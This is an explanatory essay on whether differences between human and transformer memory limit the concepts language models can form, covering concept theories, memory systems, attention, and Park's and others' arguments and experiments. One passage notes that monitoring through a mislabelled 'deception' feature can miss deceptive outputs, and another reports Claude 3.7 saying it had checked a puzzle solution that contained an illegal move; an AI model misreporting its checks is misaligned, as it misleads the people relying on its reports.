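# Whether differences from human memory limit the concepts AI systems can form

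## What do people and transformers each use as memory, and what is a concept?

A transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. It holds information in its weights, which are numbers set by training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and in its context window, which is the input it can attend to at one time. People, by contrast, remember particular events, hold only a few items in mind at once, and tend to retain what they needed, enjoyed or feared. Some researchers argue that these differences prevent transformers from forming concepts as people do. In one version of the argument, a transformer has only implicit memory, which shows in performance without any recollection of an event, and human concepts need more than implicit memory.

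This question matters in practice because much work on AI safety describes models in terms of human concepts. Researchers look inside a model for features, which are patterns or directions in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input) that stand for something identifiable. They give these features names such as "deception", and they also steer models by adding or removing a feature to see how behaviour changes. Both practices assume that the model has something close to the concept in the label. Suppose that a feature labelled "deception" responds to lies in novels and in courtrooms but not to a misleading chart. Anyone who trusts the label and monitors the model through that feature will miss the chart.

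Experiments on a model's memory need similar care. Researchers can alter a model far more freely than a brain. But according to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in the two, they usually alter a factual association, a temporary state or a stored record, and not "a lived episode embedded in perception and emotion".

### What a concept is

A concept is a mental or internal representation that groups things together and supports inference about them. Someone with the concept BIRD can group an unfamiliar creature on the lawn with robins and sparrows, and infer that it hatched from an egg without having seen it hatch. *Categories and Concepts*, a Noba textbook chapter by the psychologist Gregory Murphy, says that this ability to extend what people learn from a limited number of objects to any number of new ones is central to intelligent behaviour. Concept formation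 is the process by which a learner acquires a concept.

Not all philosophers accept that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects such as the meanings of words. Cognitive scientists take the first view by default. On the second, having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The choice of view affects what counts as evidence about a machine's concepts. Behavioural tests measure concepts directly if concepts are abilities, but testing a claim about representations also requires examining the machine's activations.

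Theorists also disagree about what a concept contains. On the classical theory, it is a definition, a set of features that every member must have and that together suffice for membership. For example, BACHELOR combines UNMARRIED and MAN. Few everyday concepts can be defined this neatly. A dog that loses a leg or its bark is still a dog. People are also unsure where their own categories end. In a 1978 experiment described in Noba's chapter, the psychologists McCloskey and Glucksberg asked the same people questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" twice, two weeks apart, and found that they changed their answers about borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time.

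Prototype theory replaces the definition with a weighted list of features. For BIRD, wings and feathers carry a very high weight, eating worms a lower one, and living in Antarctica a lower one still, though not zero. On this view, people classify a new animal by checking how well it matches the list. This explains why they judge some members to be better examples than others and recognise them faster, which the classical theory does not explain. A robin shares most of its features with other birds, whereas a penguin does not fly or sing and overlaps with fish because it swims with fin-like wings. Familiarity explains much less of the difference, since most people see rugs as often as tables, yet a table is a far more typical piece of furniture.

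According to exemplar theory, the concept BIRD is a collection of remembered birds rather than a summary of them. A person classifies a new animal by adding up its similarity to the stored examples of each category. The theory has fit the data better than prototype theory in most laboratory comparisons, although those experiments usually show people a small number of items over and over, which is not how people learn everyday categories. Because these concepts consist of remembered instances, a learner that kept no instances could not have them. But an exemplar need not be a memory of an event. A person can remember what a particular heron looked like without remembering when or where they saw it.

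Neither theory explains considered judgements well. When the psychologist Frank Keil described a raccoon dyed and surgically altered to look like a skunk, adults and children over four agreed that it was still a raccoon. Results like this led to the "theory theory", which holds that a concept works like a term in a small scientific theory. In this case, the theory is about what makes an animal the kind of animal it is. Many researchers now accept that concepts have several kinds of structure, and some, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would stop treating concepts as a single kind of thing. A machine could therefore match people's prototypes without matching the theories they use in considered judgements.

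A model's concepts can be human-like in four senses: content, structure, learning and use. Content is what a concept covers. For example, a model matches people on BIRD if it includes penguins and excludes bats. Structure is how concepts relate to one another, such as whether ROBIN is closer to SPARROW than to PENGUIN, and whether all three fall under ANIMAL. Learning is how the learner acquired the concept. A child sees birds at particular places and times, often while someone points at them, whereas a language model learns mostly from large amounts of text. Use is how flexibly the learner applies the concept, for example to consider which other birds might carry a parasite after hearing that one finch does.

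The content, structure, use and learning of concepts can vary separately. An alphabetical checklist of the world's bird species covers content very well but has almost none of the structure of human concepts. Two learners can also reach the same structure in different ways. An argument that starts from differences in memory is first an argument about learning, and it needs a further step to support any conclusion about content, structure or use.

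### How people remember

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory from semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, with their time and place. Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts and meanings, detached from the events in which the person learned it. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) introduces the distinction with the example of a teacher who points at a map and tells the class that Paris is the capital of France. For a while a pupil can recall the room and the teacher's voice, but years later only the fact is left. Concepts are usually considered part of semantic memory.

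Brain damage can impair memory for events and knowledge of concepts to very different degrees. Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing tissue from the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. This region includes the hippocampus, which quickly binds the parts of an event into one memory. H.M. could no longer form new memories, yet he performed much like healthy people on semantic tasks. He knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it took place or who came. Semantic dementia shows roughly the reverse pattern. Patients lose their grasp of concepts while their memory for events holds up comparatively well. The damage centres on the anterior temporal lobe, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe as a hub that brings together what an apple looks like, how one holds it and what it is called.

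The boundary between episodic and semantic memory is less sharp than these cases suggest. Addis and Szpunar (2024), in *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, point out that Tulving first offered the distinction as a "pretheoretical" way to organise observations, and that memories of events are full of general knowledge. They also doubt that the brain records the time of each event. People seem to work out when something happened from what they remember of it, such as snow that places it in winter or a new flat that places it after a move. If that is right, a machine whose memories have no timestamps does not lack something that people have.

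The theory of complementary learning systems tries to explain why a brain should have two ways of learning. Any learner that changes fast enough to store a new event at once risks damaging what it already knows. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. According to the theory, the brain divides the work between two regions. The hippocampus gives each event its own largely separate set of neurons, so it can store a new memory immediately without disturbing older ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and uses overlapping sets of neurons, so it gradually builds up what many experiences have in common.

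*Sleep Benefits Memory for Semantic Category Structure While Preserving Exemplar-Specific Information* applies the theory to the concept BIRD. Wings, beaks, feathers, hollow bones and the name "bird" tend to occur together or not at all. A child's hippocampus stores new information while the child is awake and replays it during sleep, and the cortex gradually integrates it with existing knowledge until one property predicts the others. The cortex uses overlapping codes, which reveal what different encounters with birds had in common, as the separate codes in the hippocampus do not. But because the cortex's codes overlap, a burst of new learning can overwrite old knowledge unless the brain mixes new and old together.

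Later evidence suggests that the hippocampus may contribute to generalisation directly, as well as supplying the cortex with material. People can pick up regularities within minutes, such as which shapes in a long stream tend to follow each other, and that is too fast for a cortex that learns over days, months and years. In two studies that Singh and Schapiro review, patients with amnesia performed at or near chance on such tasks, though they were tested after the learning phase and may have learned the patterns and then forgotten them. Singh and Schapiro propose that the hippocampus is itself divided into a faster and a slower pathway. In their account, one stores separate episodes after a single exposure, while the other learns somewhat more gradually, using overlapping codes, and extracts what the episodes share.

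Working memory is the small store in which people hold and manipulate information during a task. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that its contents last some 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, and that estimates of its capacity have fallen from about seven chunks to about four. A chunk is whatever a person already treats as one unit, so a well-learned pair of words can count as one chunk. When experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks regardless of list length, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*. In the best-known model, from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, one component holds sounds, another holds images, and a central executive directs what happens to both. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) see more agreement than difference between this model and its rivals,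 and regard the nature of executive control as the main open problem.

An animal's needs, rewards and emotions steer what it attends to, does and remembers. Together they form a motivational system, which biases all of these systems. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines motivational states as those in which an animal acts to obtain rewards it anticipates or to avoid punishers, and emotional states as those that follow when the reward or punisher arrives or fails to arrive. Much of motivation comes from the body. According to *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality*, detectors for bodily conditions such as hunger, thirst and temperature all act through one general seeking system, which sends the animal out to explore.

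Motivation affects where an animal goes and what it looks at, and also which of the resulting experiences it remembers. *Intrinsic Reward Modulates Word Learning in Both Oral and Written Contexts* describes two experiments on this. In one, people recognised scenes better if a cue promising a high reward had come first. In the other, learners had enjoyed the new words they still remembered a day later more than those they forgot. Much of this selection appears to depend on dopamine, a chemical messenger, acting on a loop between the midbrain and the hippocampus. *Memory for rewards guides retrieval* reports that animal studies also suggest dopamine tags certain memories for replay during sleep. If so, the memories that reach the slow learner would already reflect what the animal cared about.

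### How a transformer stores and retrieves information

During training a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Later rounds of training may use a reward for good answers instead. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, explain what this process leaves behind in a linear layer, the simple building block that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights:

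$$W = W_0 + \sum_n x_n^{\top} e_n$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before training, $x_n$ is the layer's input at training step $n$, and $e_n$ is the error signal at that step, scaled by the learning rate. Every training input adds a term to the matrix, so in a formal sense none is lost. But these terms are summed into one set of numbers, and the trained matrix does not show which text supplied which part.

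The context window keeps its items apart. For each token the model takes the current activations $x$ and multiplies them by three weight matrices to get a key, a value and a query. The key works like an entry in a book's index and the value like the text on the page it refers to, an arrangement that Gershman and colleagues also propose for the brain, with keys in the medial temporal lobe and values in the neocortex. The query is the search term. Attention, the operation by which a transformer retrieves information from earlier positions in its input, compares the query $q$ with every available key $k_n$ and returns a blend of the values $v_n$:

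$$\text{output} = \sum_{n} \alpha_n v_n, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_n / \sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D}\right)}$$

The product $q \cdot k_n$ measures how well the query and key match, and $D$ is the number of entries in each. The softmax function, which consists of the exponential and the division, turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_n$ that add up to one.

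For example, suppose the window contains three items, "robin", "penguin" and "truck". Let $D$ be 4 and the query be (2, 0, 2, 0), which we can read as a search for birds. In each value, the first number stands for flying (1 for yes, −1 for no) and the second for having wheels.

| Stored item | Key | Match with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
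| robin | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | (1, 0) |
| penguin | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 | (−1, 0) |
| truck | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | (0, 1) |

The output is 0.705 × (1, 0) + 0.259 × (−1, 0) + 0.035 × (0, 1), or about (0.45, 0.04). The result leans towards flying, though the penguin weakens it, and the truck adds a small wheels component. Without the division by √4, the robin's weight would rise to about 0.88 and the truck's would fall to nearly zero. The scaling keeps the best match from taking nearly all the weight when keys are long.

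Real models run many such operations in parallel, each with its own three matrices, and repeat them through many layers. They also save the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes as a memory that gains new key–value pairs as the model generates text. The three matrices are part of the model's weights and stay fixed, while the queries, keys and values depend on the text in the window.

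A model can nevertheless pick up something new from its input. Murphy's chapter mentions an invented category, the "donker", which is an underwater building with thick windows. Divers live there, reach it by submarine and keep fish as pets. If a user types in that description and asks whether a donker would suit somebody who is afraid of deep water, a current model will answer sensibly, although its weights haven't changed. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by material in the context window. The change lasts only while the description is in the window.

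Developers could update the weights after every conversation, but normally they do not. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in brains and AI agents, cite the cost of training and the risk of catastrophic forgetting. Forgetting is a risk because the network stores what it learns from different examples in the same weights. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* illustrates this with a network that recognises spoken words. If researchers teach the trained network only one new word, the quick change in the weights overwrites other words that depend on them. Complementary learning systems are supposed to solve this problem in the brain. Freezing the weights avoids it but gives up plasticity, the ability to learn by changing the weights. The model then has no information about events after its training data end unless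 someone puts it into the context window.

### External stores and a borrowed vocabulary

Current AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, usually get round this limit with a store outside the network. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the store's operation into three parts. The system first extracts information from an interaction that may be useful later. It then merges the new entries with the old, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little value. When the agent next has to act, the system searches the store and places the relevant entries in the context window, a step called retrieval. The entries can be simple. One early design that Liang and colleagues describe saves each interaction as a short text with a timestamp and an importance score. The network does not learn from this process, and it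 handles the entries like any other text.

Engineers often call such a store "episodic memory", and the context window "working memory". Recent surveys warn against reading much into these names. Hu and colleagues complain that loosely defined terms have obscured what different systems do. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the human categories only as a design vocabulary and attaches a warning to each: the episodes an agent retrieves are engineered records, not recollections, and a long context window is no substitute for durable memory. The glossary in *From Observation to Intervention* states that language models have no lived episodic memory. Even where the functions look alike, the mechanisms can differ greatly. Attention has effectively lossless access to what is in the window, as *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context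 Language Models* (2026) observes, while people lose much of what they try to recall.

The table below gives the nearest transformer counterpart to each human memory system. Several rows share a counterpart because a transformer has fewer separate parts.

| Human system | Nearest counterpart in a transformer | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Earlier text in the context window; dated entries in an external store | Access within the window is almost lossless, but ends when the text leaves it. Entries in a store are notes with no remembered experience behind them. |
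| Semantic memory, largely in the neocortex | Knowledge in the weights | People go on revising what they know. Weights normally stop changing when training ends. |
| Working memory | The context window and its cache of keys and values | People hold about three or four chunks. The largest windows hold tokens by the million, according to Liang and colleagues. |
| Hippocampus | The new key and value that attention makes available for each token | Both take in new material at once, but a hippocampal memory can outlast the task by years. |
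| Complementary learning systems | Slow training of the weights, combined with fast use of the window | No routine process carries material from the window into the weights, as replay does from hippocampus to cortex. |
| Motivational system | The error or reward signal in training | The signal shapes the weights during training only. It serves no bodily need, and during use it does not select what the system keeps. |

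## Why would a different memory prevent human-like concepts?

A difference in memory limits a transformer's concepts only if human-like concepts depend on the part that transformers lack. The general argument has this form:

1. People have some system X that shapes what they remember, such as episodic memory, a small working memory, or needs and goals.
2. Transformers lack X, and nothing in them does the same job.
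3. A learner with neither X nor a substitute cannot form human-like concepts.
4. Therefore transformers cannot form human-like concepts.

Researchers can often show that transformers lack a feature of human memory by inspecting the architecture. Showing that human-like concepts require that feature is usually harder, because it takes evidence about learners without it. Much of that evidence comes from people with damage to the hippocampus. Even a clear result in these patients shows what a human brain needs, and other kinds of learners may not need the same thing.

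X must also mean the same thing in both premises. If episodic memory means recollecting an event one has lived through, transformers plainly lack it, but knowing that herons eat fish does not seem to require recollecting a particular afternoon. If it means storing separate records quickly, the requirement is more plausible, but the context window already stores separate records. The conclusion also depends on what "human-like" means. If it refers to how concepts are learned, the conclusion is plainly true of a model trained on text but not very interesting, because the dispute is about the content, structure and use of concepts.

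The strong version of the conclusion is that no amount of training would give a transformer human-like concepts. The weak version is that a transformer can acquire them, but needs many more examples than a person does or applies them less flexibly. One clear case of a transformer with a human-like concept would refute the strong version. Testing the weak version requires measuring how much data a model needs and where it fails to apply what it has learned. In monitoring, labeling a feature "deception" is always wrong if the strong version is true. If only the weak version is true, the label may be right in ordinary cases and fail in unusual ones.

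### Park's case that language models have only implicit memory

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sangjun Park (2026) defends a strong version in which X is explicit memory. Explicit memory holds facts and events that people can consciously recall, so it includes episodic and semantic memory. Implicit memory consists of habits, conditioned responses and skills such as riding a bicycle. Park writes mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across all cognitive tasks, but the argument extends to concepts because Park places them in semantic memory.

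Park argues that language models learn the way implicit memory does. In people, implicit memory supports pattern recognition and fluent language, while planning, logical reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own knowledge) rely on explicit memory. Park cites a 2024 study in which explicit memory predicted schoolchildren's mathematical skills and memory for procedures had little influence. Park concludes that models cannot acquire these higher abilities without an explicit memory. ICML lists *Position* under a softer title, which changes explicit memory from "the" cornerstone to "a" cornerstone, but the abstract there still includes the claim that the higher abilities "cannot arise solely from implicit statistical learning".

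Park gives four grounds for the likeness:

- **Gradual learning.** The hippocampus can store an event after one exposure. Habits take many repetitions, and so does training, in which one or two examples barely change the weights.
- **Dense coding.** The hippocampus uses a small set of neurons for each memory. The basal ganglia, deep brain structures that learn habits, receive dense signals from the cortex, and a language model likewise spreads its activity across much of the network.
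- **Error-driven learning.** In the basal ganglia, dopamine signals how far a reward differed from what the animal predicted, and connections change accordingly. Gradient descent also changes weights according to an error. The hippocampus links things that occur together, whether or not anyone predicted them.
- **Automatic action.** A driver who has to stop suddenly presses the brake without reconstructing any past episode. Park thinks that a prompt triggers the next word in much the same way.

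These points describe the weights fairly well, but not the context window. A model that has read one description of a donker, the invented underwater building, can use the concept immediately, without repetition or an error signal. Park treats the window as working memory and grants that models reason well within it. The first two grounds, gradual learning and dense coding, are also just as consistent with semantic memory as with implicit memory, because the neocortex, where semantic memory largely resides, also learns slowly and uses overlapping codes.

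Park illustrates the claim about understanding with 17 × 6. A person breaks the problem down using number concepts, the definition of multiplication and known arithmetic facts to get 102. A language model may write out similar steps and also get 102, but Park compares this to operating an abacus. Someone can learn to move the beads correctly without understanding the numbers or why the procedure works.

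The abacus comparison shows that a correct answer, even with correct working, does not establish understanding. But it fits poorly with Park's other argument, that statistical learners struggle with problems outside their training. An abacus operator who understood nothing would still get new sums right, because the bead rules work for numbers the operator has never seen. An examiner could detect the missing concept only by asking something the rules do not cover, such as whether 17 × 6 is larger than 16 × 7 and why.

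### What an explicit memory would have to do

Park specifies the missing system as a module attached to a network. The module receives the current memory state $M$ and an embedding $E$, which is a list of numbers the network has computed for the current input. It returns a change to the memory, $\Delta M$, and a retrieved embedding, $Y$. The memory state consists of a matrix $P$, which links each of $n$ index units to a stored pattern, and a matrix $A$, which holds the strengths of the connections between units. $S$ is the index for an input, and $F_S$ is the set of units active in it.

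| Requirement | What the memory must do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse indexing | Represent an input by a few active units that point to the full pattern | $S = \text{sparsify}(E)$, $\lVert S \rVert_0 \ll n$, $P^{\top}S \approx E$ |
| Error-independent update | Store an input whether or not a prediction was wrong | $\nabla_{p,e}\,\Delta M = 0$ |
| Associative construction | Strengthen connections between units that are active together | $\Delta A_{i,j} > 0$ for $i, j \in F_S$ |
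| Pattern separation | Give two inputs codes that are less alike than the inputs | $\text{sim}(S_1, S_2) < \text{sim}(E_1, E_2)$ |
| Pattern completion | Recover a whole pattern from part of it | $S^{\text{retrieved}} = \sigma(A\,S^{\text{partial}})$, $Y = P^{\top}S^{\text{retrieved}}$ |
| Dynamicity | Go on changing with experience | $M_{t+1} = M_t + \Delta M_t$ |
| High and instant plasticity | Recover an input from a partial cue one step after a single exposure | $Y_{t+1} \approx E_t$ |
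| Adaptive forgetting | Weaken connections between active and inactive units | $\Delta A_{i,j} \le 0$ for $i \in F_S$, $j \notin F_S$ |

Here $\lVert S \rVert_0$ counts the active units, $p$ is a prediction, $e$ is its error, and $\sigma$ is a rule that keeps only the most strongly activated units. Park allows errors to influence what the memory stores, as long as they do not drive the update as they do in gradient descent.

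A small example shows how pattern separation and completion work together. Suppose someone sees a heron at a pond on two days. On Sunday it rains hard and a dog barks in the distance. On Monday it drizzles and the dog is close. Four numbers give the strength of heron, pond, rain and dog, so Sunday is (3, 2, 2, 1) and Monday is (3, 2, 1, 2). The memory has six index units, one for each pair of elements, and a unit fires when the strengths of its pair add up to at least 5. The last column shows a later cue, (3, 0, 2, 0), which contains only the heron and the heavy rain.

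| Index unit | Sunday | Monday | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| heron + pond | 5, fires | 5, fires | 3 |
| heron + rain | 5, fires | 4 | 5, fires |
| heron + dog | 4 | 5, fires | 3 |
| pond + rain | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| pond + dog | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| rain + dog | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The two days are very similar as inputs, with a cosine similarity of 17/18, or about 0.94, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Each day's index has two active units, and the days share one of them, so the indexes have a similarity of only 0.5, a reduction called pattern separation.

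Storing a day adds 1 to the connection between any two units that fired together. The cue fires only the heron–rain unit, which is connected to heron–pond (from Sunday) but not to heron–dog. Following the connection restores Sunday's full index. Let $P$ link heron–pond to (3, 2, 0, 0), heron–rain to (0, 0, 2, 1) and heron–dog to (0, 0, 1, 2). Adding the patterns for the two restored units gives (3, 2, 2, 1). The memory has recovered the pond and the distant dog, neither of which was in the cue, through a process called pattern completion.

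A cue of heron and pond alone would fire a unit that both days share, activate all three units and return (3, 2, 3, 3), a blend of the two days. The example can also include forgetting. Suppose that storing Monday weakens the connection between heron–pond and heron–rain from 1 to 0.8, and that retrieval follows connections of at least 0.5. Sunday can still be retrieved, but two more days like Monday would weaken the connection to 0.4, and the cue would no longer retrieve Sunday.

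This procedure does not group herons with sparrows or support the inference that a heron hatched from an egg. The module stores and returns embeddings that the network has already computed. If those embeddings do not represent the heron as a bird, neither will the memory. Park acknowledges this dependence and says it is an open question whether a language model's internal reasoning is explicit in the relevant sense. Separate encounters with birds are supposed to contribute to a concept through the transfer of memories to the cortex, which Park leaves for later work. A system could therefore meet all eight requirements and still not form new concepts.

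### Statistical clusters and learned concepts

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They compare human and machine judgement in seven stages and find a "fault line" at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. Memory comes under experience. People interpret a new situation using remembered events, an early-developing sense of how objects and minds behave, and concepts acquired through education and practice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models have none of these, and that a model's apparent concepts are "statistical clusters reflecting how words are distributed across training data".

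Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their argument on treating text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token is a point, the model supplies probabilities for the next step, and the text is the path. Many paths pass through the same regions of the graph because certain phrasings are common, and the researchers say that observers mistake this for conceptual stability. More data and larger models refine the probabilities without changing the kind of process. For the same reason, the researchers do not count accurate answers as evidence of concepts.

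The random-walk picture describes a model's output and is compatible with almost any way of computing the probabilities. One could also describe a person typing a letter as moving from word to word with certain probabilities, but that description would not show whether the person had concepts.

The contrast between clusters and concepts is also less clear than it sounds. If prototype theory is right, the human concept BIRD is a kind of statistical cluster, so a model's cluster could be much like a human concept in content and structure. It might still lack the causal knowledge behind people's judgements about Keil's altered raccoon. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack causal understanding, and they predict specific failures that experiments can test, such as treating physically impossible events as plausible. They also argue that clusters are not concepts because they do not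 come from "experience or education". That argument defines concepts by how they are learned, so it does not show that a model's clusters differ from human concepts in content, structure or use.

### Does the way something is learned determine what is learned?

Park argues that human implicit memory cannot do algebra, that models learn as human implicit memory does, and that models therefore cannot really do algebra either. This assumes that the limits of human implicit memory come at least mostly from how it learns. But they could have other causes, such as the particular inputs the basal ganglia receive or a person having only one lifetime of experience.

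Park's explanation of why models succeed anyway widens this gap. Models see more text than anyone could read, and gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight, which Park thinks would take more resources than any organism has. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, a failed attempt does an AI system almost no harm but can kill an animal. Park concludes that people "have never fully realized" the potential of implicit learning. That may well be right, but then we cannot infer the limits of implicit learning from human failures. Evidence from patients and schoolchildren shows what implicit memory does at the scale of a human life, and language models operate at a very different scale.

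Park does give reasons to expect a limit. Models depend on developers to supply new data. Reinforcement learning exceeds human performance only where the possible actions are well defined and answers are easy to check, as in Go or formal mathematics. Outside such areas, a learner has to get more from each experience, for instance by remembering after one bad meal which fruit made it ill. This is a good argument for the weak version, since it concerns how hard concepts are to learn. It doesn't show that a concept learned with great difficulty must differ from the human one.

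The rival view, which comes from complementary learning systems theory, is that a language model resembles the neocortex and that its weights hold something like semantic memory. Park agrees with the theory that AI needs a counterpart to the hippocampus, but rejects this account of the weights for four reasons:

- **Relations.** Someone who understands addition can work out subtraction after hearing that it is the reverse. Models that learned "A is B" in training often fail to retrieve "B is A", and may know two facts without combining them.
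- **Statistical structure.** A model's internal representations match human judgements of meaning and help predict brain activity. Park replies that even word2vec, a simple program trained only on which words occur together, placed "king" minus "man" plus "woman" close to "queen".
- **Errors.** People retain information whether or not they predicted it wrongly. A network learns nothing in training without an error signal.
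- **Stability.** Further training damages what a model already knows, and irrelevant text in its window can disrupt its answers.

The failures to reverse and combine facts are evidence about use, because they show that a model cannot freely apply some of the knowledge it has stored. The other evidence is less convincing. If word co-occurrence is enough to produce human-like relations between concepts, that counts against the claim that these relations require explicit memory. As for stability, a network that forgets during further training behaves as complementary learning systems theory predicts a cortex without a hippocampus would. Park also cites patients such as H.M., whose semantic memory survived hippocampal damage, which suggests that knowledge of concepts, once acquired, does not need the hippocampus.

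### Could any result count against the argument?

Park supports the claim with conversations in which ChatGPT-5, a model from 2025, failed at simple tasks. It answered 120 when asked to add up 108 ones, though it was right when the list was half as long. It could not consistently swap the letters "a" and "e" in its writing. It first said that the sun rises in the east, then answered "West" after the user brought up a hypothesis about the Earth's rotation reversing. A person might also answer "West" if they took the question to be about the reversed Earth.

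Park thinks a model is not processing explicitly if it fails to apply knowledge that it uses successfully in a closely related case. But people are also inconsistent, for instance about whether an olive is a fruit, so inconsistency alone cannot show that a concept is missing.

Later success on these tasks would not change Park's mind. Developers collect reported failures and train on similar examples, so an improvement might only mean that the training data now cover the task. Kaj Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, takes the same position on a different set of failures, saying that success on them would provide "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI.

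One of Sotala's tasks was to rearrange six named pieces on a three-by-three board in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 moved a piece illegally and lost track of others, but said it had checked its solution. GPT-4.5 presented 30 moves as the minimum, when 15 were enough. Yet when Sotala first asked how such a puzzle might be solved in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15 moves. In another case, Claude was helping with a story. A character had left her jacket in a closet with an item in its pocket, but Claude later had her touch the item in her pocket. Sotala thinks that models apply stored templates without looking closely at the problem in front of them. Each failure would be easy to fix with training, but Sotala finds it telling that all the earlier training had not already prevented it.

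Discounting success on a published task is reasonable, but the same reasoning limits what failures can show. If having an ability doesn't change a model's chance of passing a test, it doesn't change the chance of failing either, because the two probabilities add up to one. So if failure on a new task that the model wasn't trained on counts for the claim, success on it must count against the claim. Park and Sotala both present tasks on which models failed. It would be fairer to choose a set of new tasks in advance and count the successes too.

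Sotala would take the possibility that scaling leads to AGI more seriously if generalisation again improved with model size at the earlier rate. Sotala also put the chance that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would make no difference to the overall picture at about 70 per cent, but lowered it to at most 30 after discussion under the post. One commenter reported that o3, a reasoning model, had solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program.

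Some recent successes are hard to explain by coverage. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), models worked with the rules of invented, language-like systems. The researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 representative strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one. They conclude that direct recall is implausible, though they cannot rule out exposure entirely. Willison (2026) quotes a note in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks. The training data cannot have contained a solution that nobody had found. Park could reply that the data covered the methods, and that mathematics is easy to check. But if "coverage" includes every new combination of known methods, it is unclear what a model would have to do to exceed it, and much human mathematics would count as coverage too.

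### The test Park accepts

Park describes a result that would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Developers would train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and then test whether it could do compound multiplication. Because they would control the training data, nobody could attribute success to practice. Park also suggests a more indirect test, in which a model tracks a rapidly changing situation over a long stretch without writing down the situation's current state. If the model could write the state down, Park argues, it could succeed by following a chain of automatic rules. Banning written notes would be unfair in the multiplication test, since people usually do long multiplication on paper.

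A model that passed the multiplication test would be a problem for the strong version however one interpreted the result. If passing shows that the model has explicit memory, the premise that transformers lack it is false. If the model passed using only implicit learning, explicit memory is not necessary for this kind of concept.

Two experiments come close to this design. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers or programming languages. They gave this and smaller models a few Python functions as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models did far worse than counterparts trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one, a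 model saw a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understood inverse functions, but it could also have made the one-character change by luck in 100 attempts. The training data also included some later text, since the model knew about the United Nations.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld individual skills from small models and measured how much of each skill the models learned anyway. They trained some models only on chess games in which no check occurs. When these models were given their first check, they ranked the move the player had made above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, almost as often as models with full training (68 to 71 per cent). They were worse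 than the fully trained models at telling which replies were legal. The researchers tested this with pairs of boards and the same two moves, with a different move legal on each board, so that a model ignoring the board would never get both right. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move on both boards in 65 per cent of pairs and the largest in 78 per cent, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for models with full training.

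Marosi and Antal also removed the training signal for replies to check while leaving the moves in the text, and later restored it. At their most advanced stage, the models then needed less than 1 per cent of the data a new model needs to learn the skill, or up to 7.5 per cent counting a warm-up phase without the restored examples. An equally difficult rule with scrambled answers took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the true rule, so the models had learned something specific to chess that made real replies to check easier to learn. This does not meet Park's test, because the models learned from further training examples rather than a definition, but it shows that a skill can come largely from training on other things.

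Another of their results is closer to what Park would expect. They took the smallest model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block by putting a piece in the way. On new knight checks, the probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 per cent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39 to 35 per cent. A person who understood that the king must not remain under attack would see that blocking can also answer a check. This model, which had fewer than 10 million parameters, had learned to answer knight checks without learning that general rule.

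## Do trained transformers already hold human-like concepts?

A single transformer with a clearly human-like concept would refute the strong version of the memory argument. Researchers look for such a case in trained models by searching the models' activations for individual concepts and by comparing how models and people arrange many concepts relative to one another.

### Finding a single concept

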